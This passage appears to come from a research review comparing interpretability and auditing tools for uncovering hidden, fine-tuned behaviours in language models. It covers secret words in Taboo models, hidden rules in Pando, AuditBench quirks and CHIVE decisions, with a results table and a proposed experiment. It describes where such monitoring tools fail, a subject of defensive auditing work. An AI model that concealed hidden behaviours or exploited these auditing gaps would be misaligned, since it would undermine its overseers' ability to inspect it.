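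Karvonen and colleagues also tested how well strong models can guess the cause of a behaviour from a description of it. They used four cases from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues in which autoencoders had suggested the cause of some behaviour in Opus 4.6, such as replying in Russian to an English prompt. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, each model named the autoencoder's suggested cause among its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. A tool could still help by showing which guess is right, but the tools failed to do this in CHIVE.

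*Activation Oracles* reports a small informal experiment in which Karvonen and colleagues found that simple prompting was already good at detecting a model's hallucinations, so reading activations might not be worth the trouble. There is also evidence that fine-tuned quirks are unusually concentrated. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* isolates them by keeping only the dominant direction of the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning.

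The main results fit the explanation only in part.

| Result | Source of the behaviour | Did the tool help? | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracles on secret words | Fine-tuning | Yes, compared with other white-box tools | Yes |
| Natural language autoencoder in the audit | Fine-tuning | Yes, unless a search easily found the documents | Yes |
| Gradient methods in Pando | Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
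| Other tools in Pando | Fine-tuning | No | No |
| Sparse autoencoder in the audit | Fine-tuning | No | No |
| White-box tools in AuditBench | Fine-tuning | Mainly on easier models | Partly |
| Three tools in CHIVE | Ordinary training | No | Partly |
| Original run for monitors | Ordinary training | Slightly | Does not test it |

Pando most clearly shows that a tool can fail even when the weights contain the information, because it also has to read the relevant part. No transcript showed the full rules, and the weights certainly contained them, yet most tools added nothing. Similarly, the activation oracle in the study by Szablewski and colleagues was much less successful on models that had learned the same quirk through a different training method.

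CHIVE only partly fits the explanation that the tools failed because the reader already knew the answers. Its observers had an AUROC of about 0.81, which left plenty of room for improvement.

How much a tool helps may depend more on the kind of question than on where the behaviour came from. With the Taboo models and in the autoencoder audit, the auditor has to name something, such as a word or a motive, and a verbalizer can help just by mentioning it. In CHIVE and Pando, the question is what causes a decision. Tools that list the concepts in an activation rarely answer that, whereas gradient methods measure how the output responds to the input. This would explain why tools differed in Pando, and why the verbalizers that Denamganaï and Sood tested were poor at reporting whether a hint or social pressure had changed an answer. It does not explain the AuditBench results, where white-box tools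 helped little even though the task was to name a hidden behaviour.

None of these studies varies only one of these factors. Researchers could separate them by asking both kinds of question about the same fine-tuned model, with the same tool and observer. For example, they could ask what a Taboo model's secret word is, and whether removing a particular sentence from the prompt would change its next hint. They could then ask similar questions about an ordinary model given its secret word in a prompt hidden from the observer. If the source of the behaviour matters most, the tool should help more with the fine-tuned model on both questions. If the kind of question matters most, the tool should help the observer name the word in both models but help little in predicting the effect of the edit in either.
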